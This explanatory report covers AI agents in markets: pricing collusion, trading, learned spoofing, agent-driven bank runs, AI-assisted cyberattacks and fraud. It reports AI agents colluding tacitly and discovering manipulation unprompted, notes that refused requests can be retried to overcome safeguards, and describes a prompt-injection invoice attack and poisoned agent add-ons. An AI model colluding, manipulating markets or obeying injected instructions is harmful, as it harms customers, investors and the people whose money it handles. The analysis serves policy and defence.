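In the simulations, the programs eventually earned 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over ordinary competition. Calvano and colleagues found that if one seller cut its price, a period of punishment followed, and then prices gradually returned to their earlier level. The researchers had not told the programs to collude, and the programs could not communicate.

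A program that had learned badly might also charge high prices, so the researchers tested for collusion by removing the conditions it needs. When they sharply lowered δ, the weight the programs gave to future profits, to 0.35, the extra profit fell from over 80% of the cartel level to 16%. It was also small when the programs had no memory of past prices and so could not punish a rival's price cut. With three or four sellers, the programs colluded less, but still substantially.

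### Petrol stations and language models

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Stations did not announce that they were using it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of the changes came at about the time the software became available. A station might adopt software because local conditions were already changing, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison, so the researchers used adoption decisions by the company's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt.

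Margins rose at stations with competitors nearby but not at stations with a local monopoly. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, monopolists should have gained too. In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues also reported that in markets with just two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software. According to MSI (2024), a marketing research institute where one of the study's authors gave a talk, margins rose by 30% in markets with two or three stations if all of them used the software. For a station that keeps 10 cents on each litre, that would be another 3 cents, or €1.50 on a 50-litre tank. The study does not establish whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or had softened competition in some other way.

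Firms are now trying language models for pricing, which do not need to learn a market from scratch. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the first experiments of this kind, in which Fish and colleagues found that language-model agents reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues then tested how well such collusion survives when the sellers differ. Their agents used the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and saw their own prices, sales and profits, but not the formula for demand. The researchers made agents patient or short-sighted by prompting them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

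| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents using a larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
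| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |

The reasons the two patient agents generated for their prices emphasized avoiding a price war. When one model was larger, it tended to lead on price and the smaller one followed, so the difference in model quality did not protect customers. A separate test with GPT-5-mini showed that collusion was also sensitive to instructions against it.

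The difference between 0% and 22% was due to how far ahead the agents were told to look. "Maximise profit over the long run" is an ordinary instruction from a respectable manager, and it was enough to raise prices. As with the dial in the die-roll experiments, an owner can benefit from higher prices without asking for them. An owner who wanted to collude could give the same instruction, and nobody could tell from the prompt which owner intended to collude.

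Customers' own AI agents may not protect them much. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. Consumers lost out even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement with each other.

### Would it happen in a real market?

Simulated markets are much simpler than real ones. At one typical setting, the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues needed 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years, and one that changed them every minute would need about 590 days. Its rival, its costs and its customers' tastes would all have to stay the same throughout. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open problem but note that prices start to rise much earlier. A firm would probably also switch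 off a program that spent its first months charging random prices.

The results of Keppo and colleagues add to these doubts. Real competitors differ in patience, data and software, and most of these differences reduced collusion in their simulations. Collusion nearly disappeared with five sellers, and many markets have more. The simulations also left out new firms, which could enter a market with high prices and undercut the existing sellers.

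The petrol stations are the main reason to take the risk seriously. They were real firms, and their margins rose where the simulations suggest they would, among a few rivals who had all adopted algorithmic pricing. Language models also avoid the long period of random pricing. The differences that protect customers could shrink if competing firms buy their pricing agents from the same supplier and feed them the same data, which would make their market more like the simulations. The danger therefore seems greatest in local markets with two to four sellers who can see each other's prices, and small in crowded markets.

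Automated pricing is already common. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of vendors had automated their prices by 2015. Keppo and colleagues note that Delta Airlines more recently announced it was using generative AI to set some domestic fares.

Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarises what defenders of pricing software see as its benefits. Software that follows the market closely may lower rents faster in a downturn, and there is some evidence that it has done so. Better forecasts might also break up a cartel, because a member that foresees high demand has more to gain from secretly cutting its price. Tenants would gain little from either effect in a city where demand stays high and all the large landlords take their prices from one program.

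### RealPage and the law

The main legal test has involved landlords in the United States. RealPage, a company in Texas, sells software that recommends rents. In 2024 the Department of Justice and several states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential lease data and that it used the data to recommend rents to all of them. The programs in the simulations learned separately, whereas RealPage was a single company that could see information from competitors that they could not lawfully have exchanged to fix prices.

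In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would stop RealPage from using rivals' confidential data to recommend rents, and would let it train its models on such data only once the data is at least a year old. RealPage would also have to change features that discouraged rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor. Keppo and colleagues think their results support the theory behind the case, because prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one agent had less data than the other.

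States have passed their own laws. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bars landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates between them. A California law in force since January 2026 applies to every industry and covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using these algorithms as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing another firm into adopting the price they recommend.

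These measures target shared software and shared data. They do much less to stop two firms' separate agents from watching public prices and learning not to undercut each other. American antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and Calvano and colleagues point out that tacit collusion between algorithms involves none. A regulator could instead ban prices above the competitive level, but it would then have to estimate that level and penalise firms that may only have told a program to make money. The other option is to preserve the differences between firms that make collusion difficult. For example, Keppo and colleagues suggest that authorities reviewing a merger consider whether it would give competing firms the same pricing objectives.

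### Scheduling and monitoring staff

Firms also use planning software to manage their employees. A scheduling program forecasts how many customers will come and finds the cheapest set of shifts that can serve them.

Suppose a café pays $15 an hour and needs four people on a busy afternoon but only two on a quiet one. Without a forecast, it schedules four people every day. With a good forecast, it can schedule only two on a quiet afternoon and save $120 over a four-hour shift. If the other two workers learn this a month ahead, they can find other work or make other plans, and much of the saving is new value because nobody spends the afternoon waiting for customers. If they learn it an hour ahead, they lose $120 in wages between them and have little use for the free time, so the café's saving comes at their expense.

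If the objective contains only wages and customers, the program will change shifts at the last minute whenever that saves money, though the café's owner may never have decided to treat the staff badly. Oregon and several American cities, including Seattle and Chicago, require large employers in some industries to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to pay extra for later changes. Such a law in effect adds a cost to the objective, so the program will cancel a shift only when the saving is larger than the compensation. A firm could also use the program to match shifts to the hours its employees prefer, which would cost little and might help it retain staff.

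Monitoring raises a similar question about who benefits. A recording of a support call can show that a new employee needs help with refunds, or give a manager a reason to dock someone's pay for a long pause. Suppose an assistant makes call-centre staff 15% more productive, as in the customer-support study. A centre that needed 100 people would need 87 to handle the same number of calls. The company could raise wages, shorten hours, answer calls faster or dismiss 13 people, and the software doesn't determine which. Employees who are hard to replace or who have a union can ask for a share of the gain. Hourly workers don't get a share automatically, and experienced staff lose some bargaining power if the assistant makes new staff nearly as good as them.

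A European Union directive on platform work, such as food delivery through an app, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. Member countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt it. The requirement should catch mistakes, such as closing a courier's account because the app recorded time stuck in traffic as idleness. It offers less protection to a courier whom the company wants to dismiss for being slow, because the manager who reviews the decision works for the company.

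## Finance: trading speed, collusion and manipulation

A pension fund that wants to sell shares usually sells them to a market maker, a firm that offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Investors pay the gap between the two prices, called the spread, whenever they trade. Until the 1990s, people on trading floors handled most of these trades. Programs now handle them, and trading has become clearly cheaper, according to the research reviewed in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). In the paper's own data on large British companies, the average spread was just over 3 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or about £3 on a £10,000 trade.

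Automation also speeds up pricing. When the price of American share futures jumps in Chicago, programs adjust the prices of related investments around the world almost at once. Someone in London who sells a fund a minute later gets a price that reflects the news, even if they haven't followed it.

Most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms began to compete over millionths of a second. Investors have much less to gain from the speed that firms have bought since then.

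### Races to trade at an old price

Suppose a market maker in London is offering 100 shares at £10.00 each when news from Chicago raises their value to £10.02. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer. At the same moment, several other firms send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a buyer's order arrives before the cancellation, the buyer makes £2 at the market maker's expense. Traders call this latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a message arrives.

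Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so they show the winner of a race to trade but none of the losers. Aquilina and colleagues obtained all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the 350 largest listed companies. Their data included 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, according to the NBER research summary *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021).

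Traders raced to trade the average FTSE 100 company's shares 537 times a day, or about once a minute. Most often, the winner beat the fastest loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of all trading, but the average race was worth only about £2. At that average, the 71,000 races a day that NBER reports were worth roughly £140,000 in total.

Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. They placed about 80%, by value, of the orders that traded at stale prices but had posted only 42% of the stale offers, so on balance they took money from everyone else who posted offers. Market makers widen their spreads to cover such losses, and ordinary investors pay as a result. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at about 0.5 basis points of trading volume, or around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The worldwide figure is an extrapolation,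 and the London data are eleven years old.

A pension fund trading £10 million of shares would lose about £500 at this rate. That is too little for the fund to do much about, but losses at the same rate on every trade add up to enough to pay for a lot of equipment.

### Why firms keep paying for speed

Trading firms have bought microwave links, undersea cables, specialised chips and rooftop space near exchanges. Each purchase can make sense for the firm even though much of the total spending is wasted, as in the caterers' contest. Suppose the races are worth £10 million a year in total and two firms each win half. One firm could win nearly all of them by paying £2 million a year for a faster link, which would raise its profit from £5 million to almost £8 million. It buys the link, and the other firm then buys one too to get its half back. Each now makes £3 million instead of £5 million, and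 the £4 million they spend on links corrects prices a few millionths of a second sooner, which doesn't help a pension fund.

The $5 billion is an estimate of how much firms compete to win, and some of it is profit for the winners. Aquilina and colleagues did not measure how much firms spend on getting ahead of each other, so the figure is not an estimate of waste.

The exchange could remove the race by changing its rules to use frequent batch auctions, in which it collects orders for a short interval and then trades them all together at a single price. Suppose the interval is a tenth of a second. When the news arrives from Chicago, the market maker almost always has time to cancel the £10.00 offer before the auction. If it fails to, the buyers' orders go into the same auction, where they have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards £10.02. Being 5 millionths of a second faster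 would matter only if the news came in the last 5 millionths of a second before an auction, about one time in 20,000.

Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. They divide the cost of the races by the average spread, which assumes that market makers would pass on the whole saving. Investors would wait a fraction of a second for their trades, which few would notice. Firms that have paid for faster links would lose most.

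### How trading programs learn to hold back

Speed matters when everyone sees the same news. A trader who knows something others don't has to avoid buying too much, which would push up the price and reveal the information.

Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1. Both pay the final price.

| | Shares bought by each | Final price | Profit for each |
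| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both compete | 3,333 | $106.67 | $11,100 |
| Both hold back | 2,500 | $105.00 | $12,500 |
| One holds back, the other buys more | 2,500 and 3,750 | $106.25 | $9,400 and $14,100 |

As with the ice-cream kiosks, both speculators do better if they hold back, but each is tempted to deviate. Here, though, neither can see the other's orders. According to HKUST Business School Magazine, this and the temptation to deviate make such cooperation difficult for human traders. Explicit agreements are also illegal.

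Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs could collude. Their simulated market has several speculators who know what an asset is worth in each period, noise traders who buy and sell at random, and investors who respond to the price but not to information about the asset. A market maker sets the price, trying to keep it close to the true value without holding too much of the asset. The speculators use Q-learning, the same trial-and-error method as the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues, and remember only the previous period's price and asset value.

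The speculators ended up earning more than they would have by competing. They got there in two different ways, depending on the market.

When there was little random trading and the price reflected information poorly, the programs learned to punish deviations from cautious trading. They could not identify who had bought too much, so they traded aggressively whenever the price moved further than it should have, which cut everyone's profit. The prospect of this punishment kept them trading cautiously the rest of the time.

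This stopped working when there was a lot of random trading or when prices tracked information closely. The programs still made excess profits, because they learned to avoid profitable risks. Suppose a program can trade cautiously and earn 100 each time, or trade boldly and earn either 0 or 210 with equal chances. Bold trading earns 105 on average, and suppose the program starts with correct estimates. If it gives the latest result a weight of 0.15 and ignores future profits, one bad result cuts its estimate for bold trading to 0.85 × 105 + 0.15 × 0 = 89. The program then switches to cautious trading, and its estimate for bold trading stays too low unless it experiments again. A lucky result would raise the estimate to 121, but the program would then keep trading boldly until a run of bad results brought the estimate below 100. Programs therefore tend to become cautious, and once they all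 have, they push the price less and share a larger profit.

Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The two mechanisms affect different people and respond differently to changes in the market.

| | Punishing deviations | Avoiding profitable risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs care more about future profit | More excess profit | Little change |
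| Less random trading | More excess profit | Less excess profit |
| Who mainly loses | Investors who respond only to the price | Noise traders |

A noise trader could be someone who sells shares to pay for a roof. In both cases, other investors also lose because trading becomes more expensive and prices reflect less accurately what companies are worth.

### Is it collusion?

Colluding normally means making a secret agreement. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) asks how there can be one when Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent.

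Brown's objection is convincing for the programs that learned to avoid risk. None of them monitored the others for deviations or used the threat of a response to deter them. Each had learned the wrong strategy from unlucky results, and the others happened to benefit. It would be strange to accuse a firm of collusion because its software traded too cautiously.

The objection is weaker for the programs that punished deviations. They gave up immediate profit because taking it would have led to losses later, and they did this more when they put more weight on the future. Ordinary caution about moving the price would not explain this, because the asset gets a new value each period and a program can't save a trading opportunity for later. Their behavior is tacit collusion, like that of the kiosks. Brown still has a point about the law, which generally requires an agreement. But the investors on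 the other side lose the same amount whether or not "collusion" is the right word.

It is less clear that any of this happens in real markets. Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* (2023) reported that there was no evidence of it, and Dou and colleagues describe their simulations as a proof of concept. All their speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings, which made collusion easier, though they say collusion does not strictly require this. They argue that real firms might also stick to similar, simple algorithms, because a firm that upgraded would provoke its rivals into upgrading until nobody made much money. The race for speed is a reason to doubt this, because trading firms had the same reason to hold back and built microwave links anyway. Firms seem more likely to end up with similar algorithms through shared suppliers,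 as with pricing agents.

### Manipulation that nobody ordered

Market manipulation creates a false impression of what an asset is worth. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders they intend to cancel, so that others see demand or supply that isn't real. The United States banned spoofing in 2010. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) explains that manipulation, including spoofing, is defined by the trader's intention.

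Intention matters because honest traders do many of the same things as manipulators. Market makers cancel offers all day, as the one in London did when the news changed, and a spoofer's cancelled order can look identical in the exchange's records. Similarly, any large purchase pushes up the price, whether the buyer wants the shares or wants to mislead others about them.

The distinction is harder to apply to a learning agent, because it may arrive at the tactic without anyone intending it. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an agent to make money in a simulated market where manipulation was possible. The agent had to start and finish with no shares, and prices had no trend of their own, so on average it could profit only from the effect of its own trades on the price. They compared the agent with a conventional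 program that was given the correct equations for the market but had to estimate the numbers in them from the same amount of data.

The agent found profitable manipulation without being given the equations. When prices were moderately volatile, it made more money than the conventional program, whose estimates were poor. The conventional program did better when prices were calm, and neither found a way to profit when they were very volatile. The result is worrying mainly because the agent needed so little knowledge of the market. A real market would be harder to exploit because other traders would adapt and the exchange would look for suspicious trades, neither of which happened in the simulation.

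Other simulations do include traders who can be misled. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes one in which an agent whose only goal was to maximise profit discovered spoofing, provided it could place and cancel orders. Across several such studies, spoofing made prices less accurate and more volatile for everyone else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes another profit-seeking agent that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. The same review reports that spoofing could be adapted to escape better and better detectors, but became less effective in the process, much as a spam email becomes less persuasive when the sender misspells words to get past a filter.

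As with pricing agents, regulators cannot tell from an instruction to maximise profit whether the owner wanted the agent to break the rules. They could judge trades by their effects instead, but every large investor would break a rule against moving prices. A rule against profiting from one's own effect on the price would target manipulation more precisely, though that effect is difficult to measure in a busy market. Regulators could also make firms test their agents in simulated markets and keep the results. Unlike a human trader, a program can be run again to see what it does without the chance to manipulate. A firm that saw its agent manipulate prices in a test and used it anyway could not claim to be unaware of the risk.

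### Agents that look after savings

Personal agents could help people who never trade shares. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which says the average American checking account pays 0.1% interest while other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $5,000 in checking earns $5 a year and could earn between $165 and $250 elsewhere. Many people leave the money where it is because moving it is a nuisance. An agent could move it for them and transfer just enough back before the rent is due.

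Most of this gain would be a transfer from banks. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. Banks also use these cheap deposits to fund loans, so borrowers might pay some of the cost.

In October 2026, a few weeks after Meta launched its Muse agent, large banks began to restrict such agents. Four of the biggest now let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and says it is still working out who is liable when an agent makes a payment. JPMorgan warned of "rogue agents" and is building its own tools, Albu reports. Both concerns are reasonable, but banks could also lose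 $47 billion a year to agents that do exactly what customers want.

### When many agents withdraw at once

A bank lends out most of its deposits and can't get the money back quickly. One household can move its savings without harming the bank, but the bank is in trouble if many customers do so at the same time.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. It has 20 in cash and loans worth 85, so it can pay everyone if they wait for the loans to be repaid. If it has to sell loans quickly, it gets only 80% of their value. When depositors withdraw 60, the bank pays out its 20 in cash and sells loans worth 50 to raise the other 40. It then has loans worth 35 and still owes 40. The remaining depositors face a loss, so anyone who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. At Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, customers asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day.

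In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a bank with fifteen depositors, all using the same language model, for up to twelve rounds. The depositors could see their own savings and slightly out-of-date information about the bank, but they could not communicate. The bank would survive if enough of them kept their money in it. Nobody had told the agents to cause trouble, but the bank failed in 77% of simulations across seven models, and in every simulation with four of those models.

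The researchers then let depositors make binding promises not to withdraw for a while. When depositors could form a group whose members had made this promise, the failure rate fell to 26%. Two other arrangements, in which the bank asked for promises with or without paying for them, also helped on average. Getting many depositors to commit early, before withdrawals had weakened the bank, mattered most.

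The 77% is not a forecast, partly because Fu and colleagues chose a bank fragile enough for the depositors' decisions to matter. They also asked each agent for its probability of withdrawing and then drew its action at random using that probability. An agent that gave a probability of only 5% in every round would still have a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in twelve rounds. The experiment shows that a bank whose depositors are all sensible, cautious agents can still fail, but not that agents would cause more bank runs than people already do.

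Deposit insurance gives most households little reason to panic, but it would not stop their agents from moving money to get a better rate. If millions of people use the same few agents, a new account paying 5% could draw deposits out of many banks on the same morning. Technical obstacles and customers' inertia make this unlikely for now, according to Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, also describes such systemic risks as mostly theoretical. But Stein tracked downloads of publicly available tools for agents and found that the share able to take actions, rather than only read or analyse information, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The fast-growing high-stakes tools included ones for financial transactions.

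### What regulators said in 2026

Financial regulators grew more concerned during 2026, mostly about future risks. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) warned that risks from AI were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank disagreed and said it was running simulations to study whether trading agents would herd (all buy or sell together).

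By June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden had gone further, saying in *Agents of change* (2026) that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated rules might be needed. Trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for low-risk work such as research, but Breeden said this could change quickly. One option was a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Reuters described the speech as a possible shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were enough (Seers, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*).

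US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in early 2025 that agents told to maximise profit might converge on coordinated manipulation, as Fitzgerald (2025) reported in *Top Fed official says AI's short-term potential is overhyped*. In a November 2026 speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), Barr said agents might notice a better rate or a sign of trouble at a bank and move deposits before the bank or its regulators could respond. Large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without proof that the customer had authorised them, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Barr called for explicit consent to specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do, as Now Finance reported in *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026).

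Checking consent would help against theft and mistakes but do little to prevent a run, because customers in a run do want their money moved. Slowing withdrawals would help more. A savings account that pays a better rate in return for a month's notice works much like the promises in the simulations, and it gives the household part of the gain its agent would have found elsewhere. Requiring a person to approve every transfer would also slow withdrawals, but Breeden considers it unrealistic to keep a human involved in everything agents do. American regulators have nevertheless privately welcomed the banks' restrictions. For now, an agent can tell a customer of one of these banks that their $5,000 is earning $5 a year, but the customer has to move the money.

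## Cybercrime and fraud: what attackers and defenders have gained

An agent that can move a customer's savings to a better account could also send them to a thief. Criminals can run their own agents and deceive other people's. Defenders use agents to find weak points in software so that its makers can fix them. Attackers seem to have gained more in 2026, mainly because many organisations are slow to install the fixes.

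### What an agent changes for a criminal

Breaking into a company's computers used to take expertise, or the money to hire an expert. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina that required little expertise or money. The attacker named the target and asked an AI model to find a way in, without saying where or how to look. Ninety minutes later the agent had found and exploited a well-known type of database flaw.

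CrowdStrike, the security company that described the case, is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave such decisions to agents. Older open-weight models are good enough for many of these groups. The models' safeguards are easy to overcome, and an attacker can retry a refused request in a new session. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast that most groups would use or adapt commercial and open models.

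Agents help attackers most when they could not have managed a break-in themselves, since experts mostly just save time. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that attackers an organisation would once have dismissed as low risk may now be considerably more dangerous.

Agents also lower the cost of each attempt, which increases the danger more for small targets than for large ones. Suppose an attempt on a ten-person firm succeeds one time in a hundred and brings in £5,000, so it is worth £50 on average. An expert whose time is worth £300 a day would not spend a day on it. If an agent can make the attempt for £5, the attacker gains £45 on average and can try a thousand such firms. A bank that would yield £5 million was already worth attacking at £300 an attempt.

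An agent can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Repeated attempts don't help against a firm with no weakness, because p is then zero.

Language models could write a convincing scam email well before they could plan, but the email is only one step in a longer job. Suppose a crime has five steps and the criminal succeeds at each 80% of the time, so the whole crime succeeds 33% of the time. A text generator that makes one step certain to succeed raises this to 41%, while an agent that raises every step to 95% brings it to 77%. An agent can also look at why a step failed and choose another approach, which the user of a text generator has to do themselves.

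People still set the goals of cyberattacks. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to help them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

### Attacks in autumn 2026

Defenders seemed busier than attackers until September. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

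The attackers were using software security professionals had designed for "red teaming", in which an organisation pays people to attack its own systems and report the weak points. An agent that can find a hospital's weak points for the hospital can also find them for an extortionist. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC sees several advantages in these tools over human attackers without them: they work faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run on a large scale.

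The NCSC also judged that none of the weaknesses were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is consistent with a real uplift for attackers, because more people can now carry out these old attacks against more targets, and a mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years can be found in minutes.

A "marked rise" could mean 20% more attacks or ten times as many. The NCSC describes the tools as noisy, meaning that their rapid, repeated attempts leave many traces. Security staff may therefore notice a larger share of AI-assisted attacks than of quiet human ones, which would distort comparisons between the two, at least until someone builds a stealthier tool.

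The judgement that nothing was new may soon be out of date. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, although the testers had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours. This test does not show that criminals have such models, but cheap open models have tended to catch up with the best ones after some months.

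### Japan's 830 reports and the FBI's warning

Japan has published the most detailed figures. Companies there must report a breach of personal information within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) give the regulator's counts, from which the daily rates can be calculated.

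| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to September 2026 | 1,264 | 6.9 |
| September 2026 alone | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The number of reports per day had doubled before October and then rose fivefold in a few weeks. Better reporting alone is unlikely to explain such a sudden jump, but one attack can lead to hundreds of reports because many companies store customer data with the same outside service. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on one such service, KARTE, that affected about 2,200 companies on 13 November. It also cites a private survey that found 237 breaches in all of November. The survey can't have counted each company affected by the KARTE attack separately, so its total is closer to the number of attacks. Of those 237 breaches, 52 were at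 providers of cloud services to businesses, compared with fewer than ten a month until the summer.

AI's role in the breaches is unconfirmed, and *Double Trouble* reports only that many are "thought" to involve AI tools. Johnson reports that attackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes it harder to tell who was responsible. The widely quoted total of 260 million people affected since April is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once. But the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number of breaches is higher.

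The FBI's warning of 5 December contains even less data. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that campaigns using AI had targeted critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, around the world since at least October. The FBI did not name the affected agencies or the culprits, and it announced no arrests. America's civilian cybersecurity agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools, but it also gave no figure. The warnings show that such attacks happen in several sectors, but not how common they are or how many would have happened without AI.

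The red-teaming tool Artex shows how quickly attack tools can spread. Attackers were abusing it within weeks of its release in July, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but a search of internet records up to late November found 8,427 Artex control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after 8 October. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so not every panel indicates criminal use. ThreatRoundup also notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

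Older figures give some idea of what was normal before the autumn. Earlier in 2026 the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). That rate had hardly changed since the previous October, and the agency traced most of the incidents to foreign governments, so part of the apparent crime wave may be espionage. Mishcon de Reya cites a report by the telecoms company Verizon in which attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. The increase is consistent with attackers using agents that are good at finding flaws, but the share would also rise if attackers stole fewer passwords.

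### Fraud against people and against their agents

Report Fraud, Britain's national fraud reporting agency, recorded a 370% increase in 2025–26 in reports that identified AI as an enabler of the fraud. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a London security think tank, cites the increase without a baseline, so readers can't tell whether reports rose from 100 to 470 or from 10,000 to 47,000.

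The figure also depends on what victims notice. Someone who loses money to a well-written email usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote it, so many cases aren't labelled as AI scams and the count is too low. But people have heard more about AI scams and may be quicker to suspect one, which would exaggerate the growth. The category also combines planning agents with fake pictures and voices. The figure is decent evidence that criminals use AI more, but weak evidence of how much more money they take.

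RUSI is more interested in how fraudsters can deceive the AI systems that people ask to choose for them, instead of deceiving the people directly. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its website closed after Next bought the brand. Fraudsters set up copies of the site to target customers who were still looking for it. In June a scam-checking service reported that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its answers to shopping questions. Customers who followed a link could still notice that something was wrong, but they would lose that chance if an agent did the buying for them.

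In a hypothetical example from RUSI, a tiny business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use different bank details. The agent obeys, and the owner never sees the payment. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. Stein notes that, in real cases, criminals have manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information and sending cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

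Criminals also plant traps in the add-ons that people download to give their agents new skills. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports on research by ESET, a security company that examined 900,000 of these add-ons. The number that ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 in the first half of 2026, which is still only about one in 300. The total number of add-ons was probably growing too, and ESET sells protection against such threats. The figures show that criminals consider agents worth attacking, but they don't show how often the attacks succeed, because they count blocked add-ons rather than victims.

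A fraudster who deceives people has to find the credulous ones. Copies of an agent are much more alike than people are, so a trick that works on one user's agent may work on a million others until the developer fixes it. The fix can also reach all of them in a day, which makes it more effective than any public warning about scams has been. Fraud against agents could therefore come in short, large bursts. For now the opportunities are limited because few people let agents buy things. The department store John Lewis says that 2.5% of its searches come from AI agents, up from 0.3% a year ago.

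It is unclear who pays when a fraudster fools an agent. British rules offer two ways to get money back, and RUSI explains why each might fail. Banks must refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, but the owner in the example authorised the agent to pay invoices. Since October 2024, banks must also reimburse customers whom a fraudster tricks into making a payment themselves, but the definition of this fraud refers to someone who manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software.

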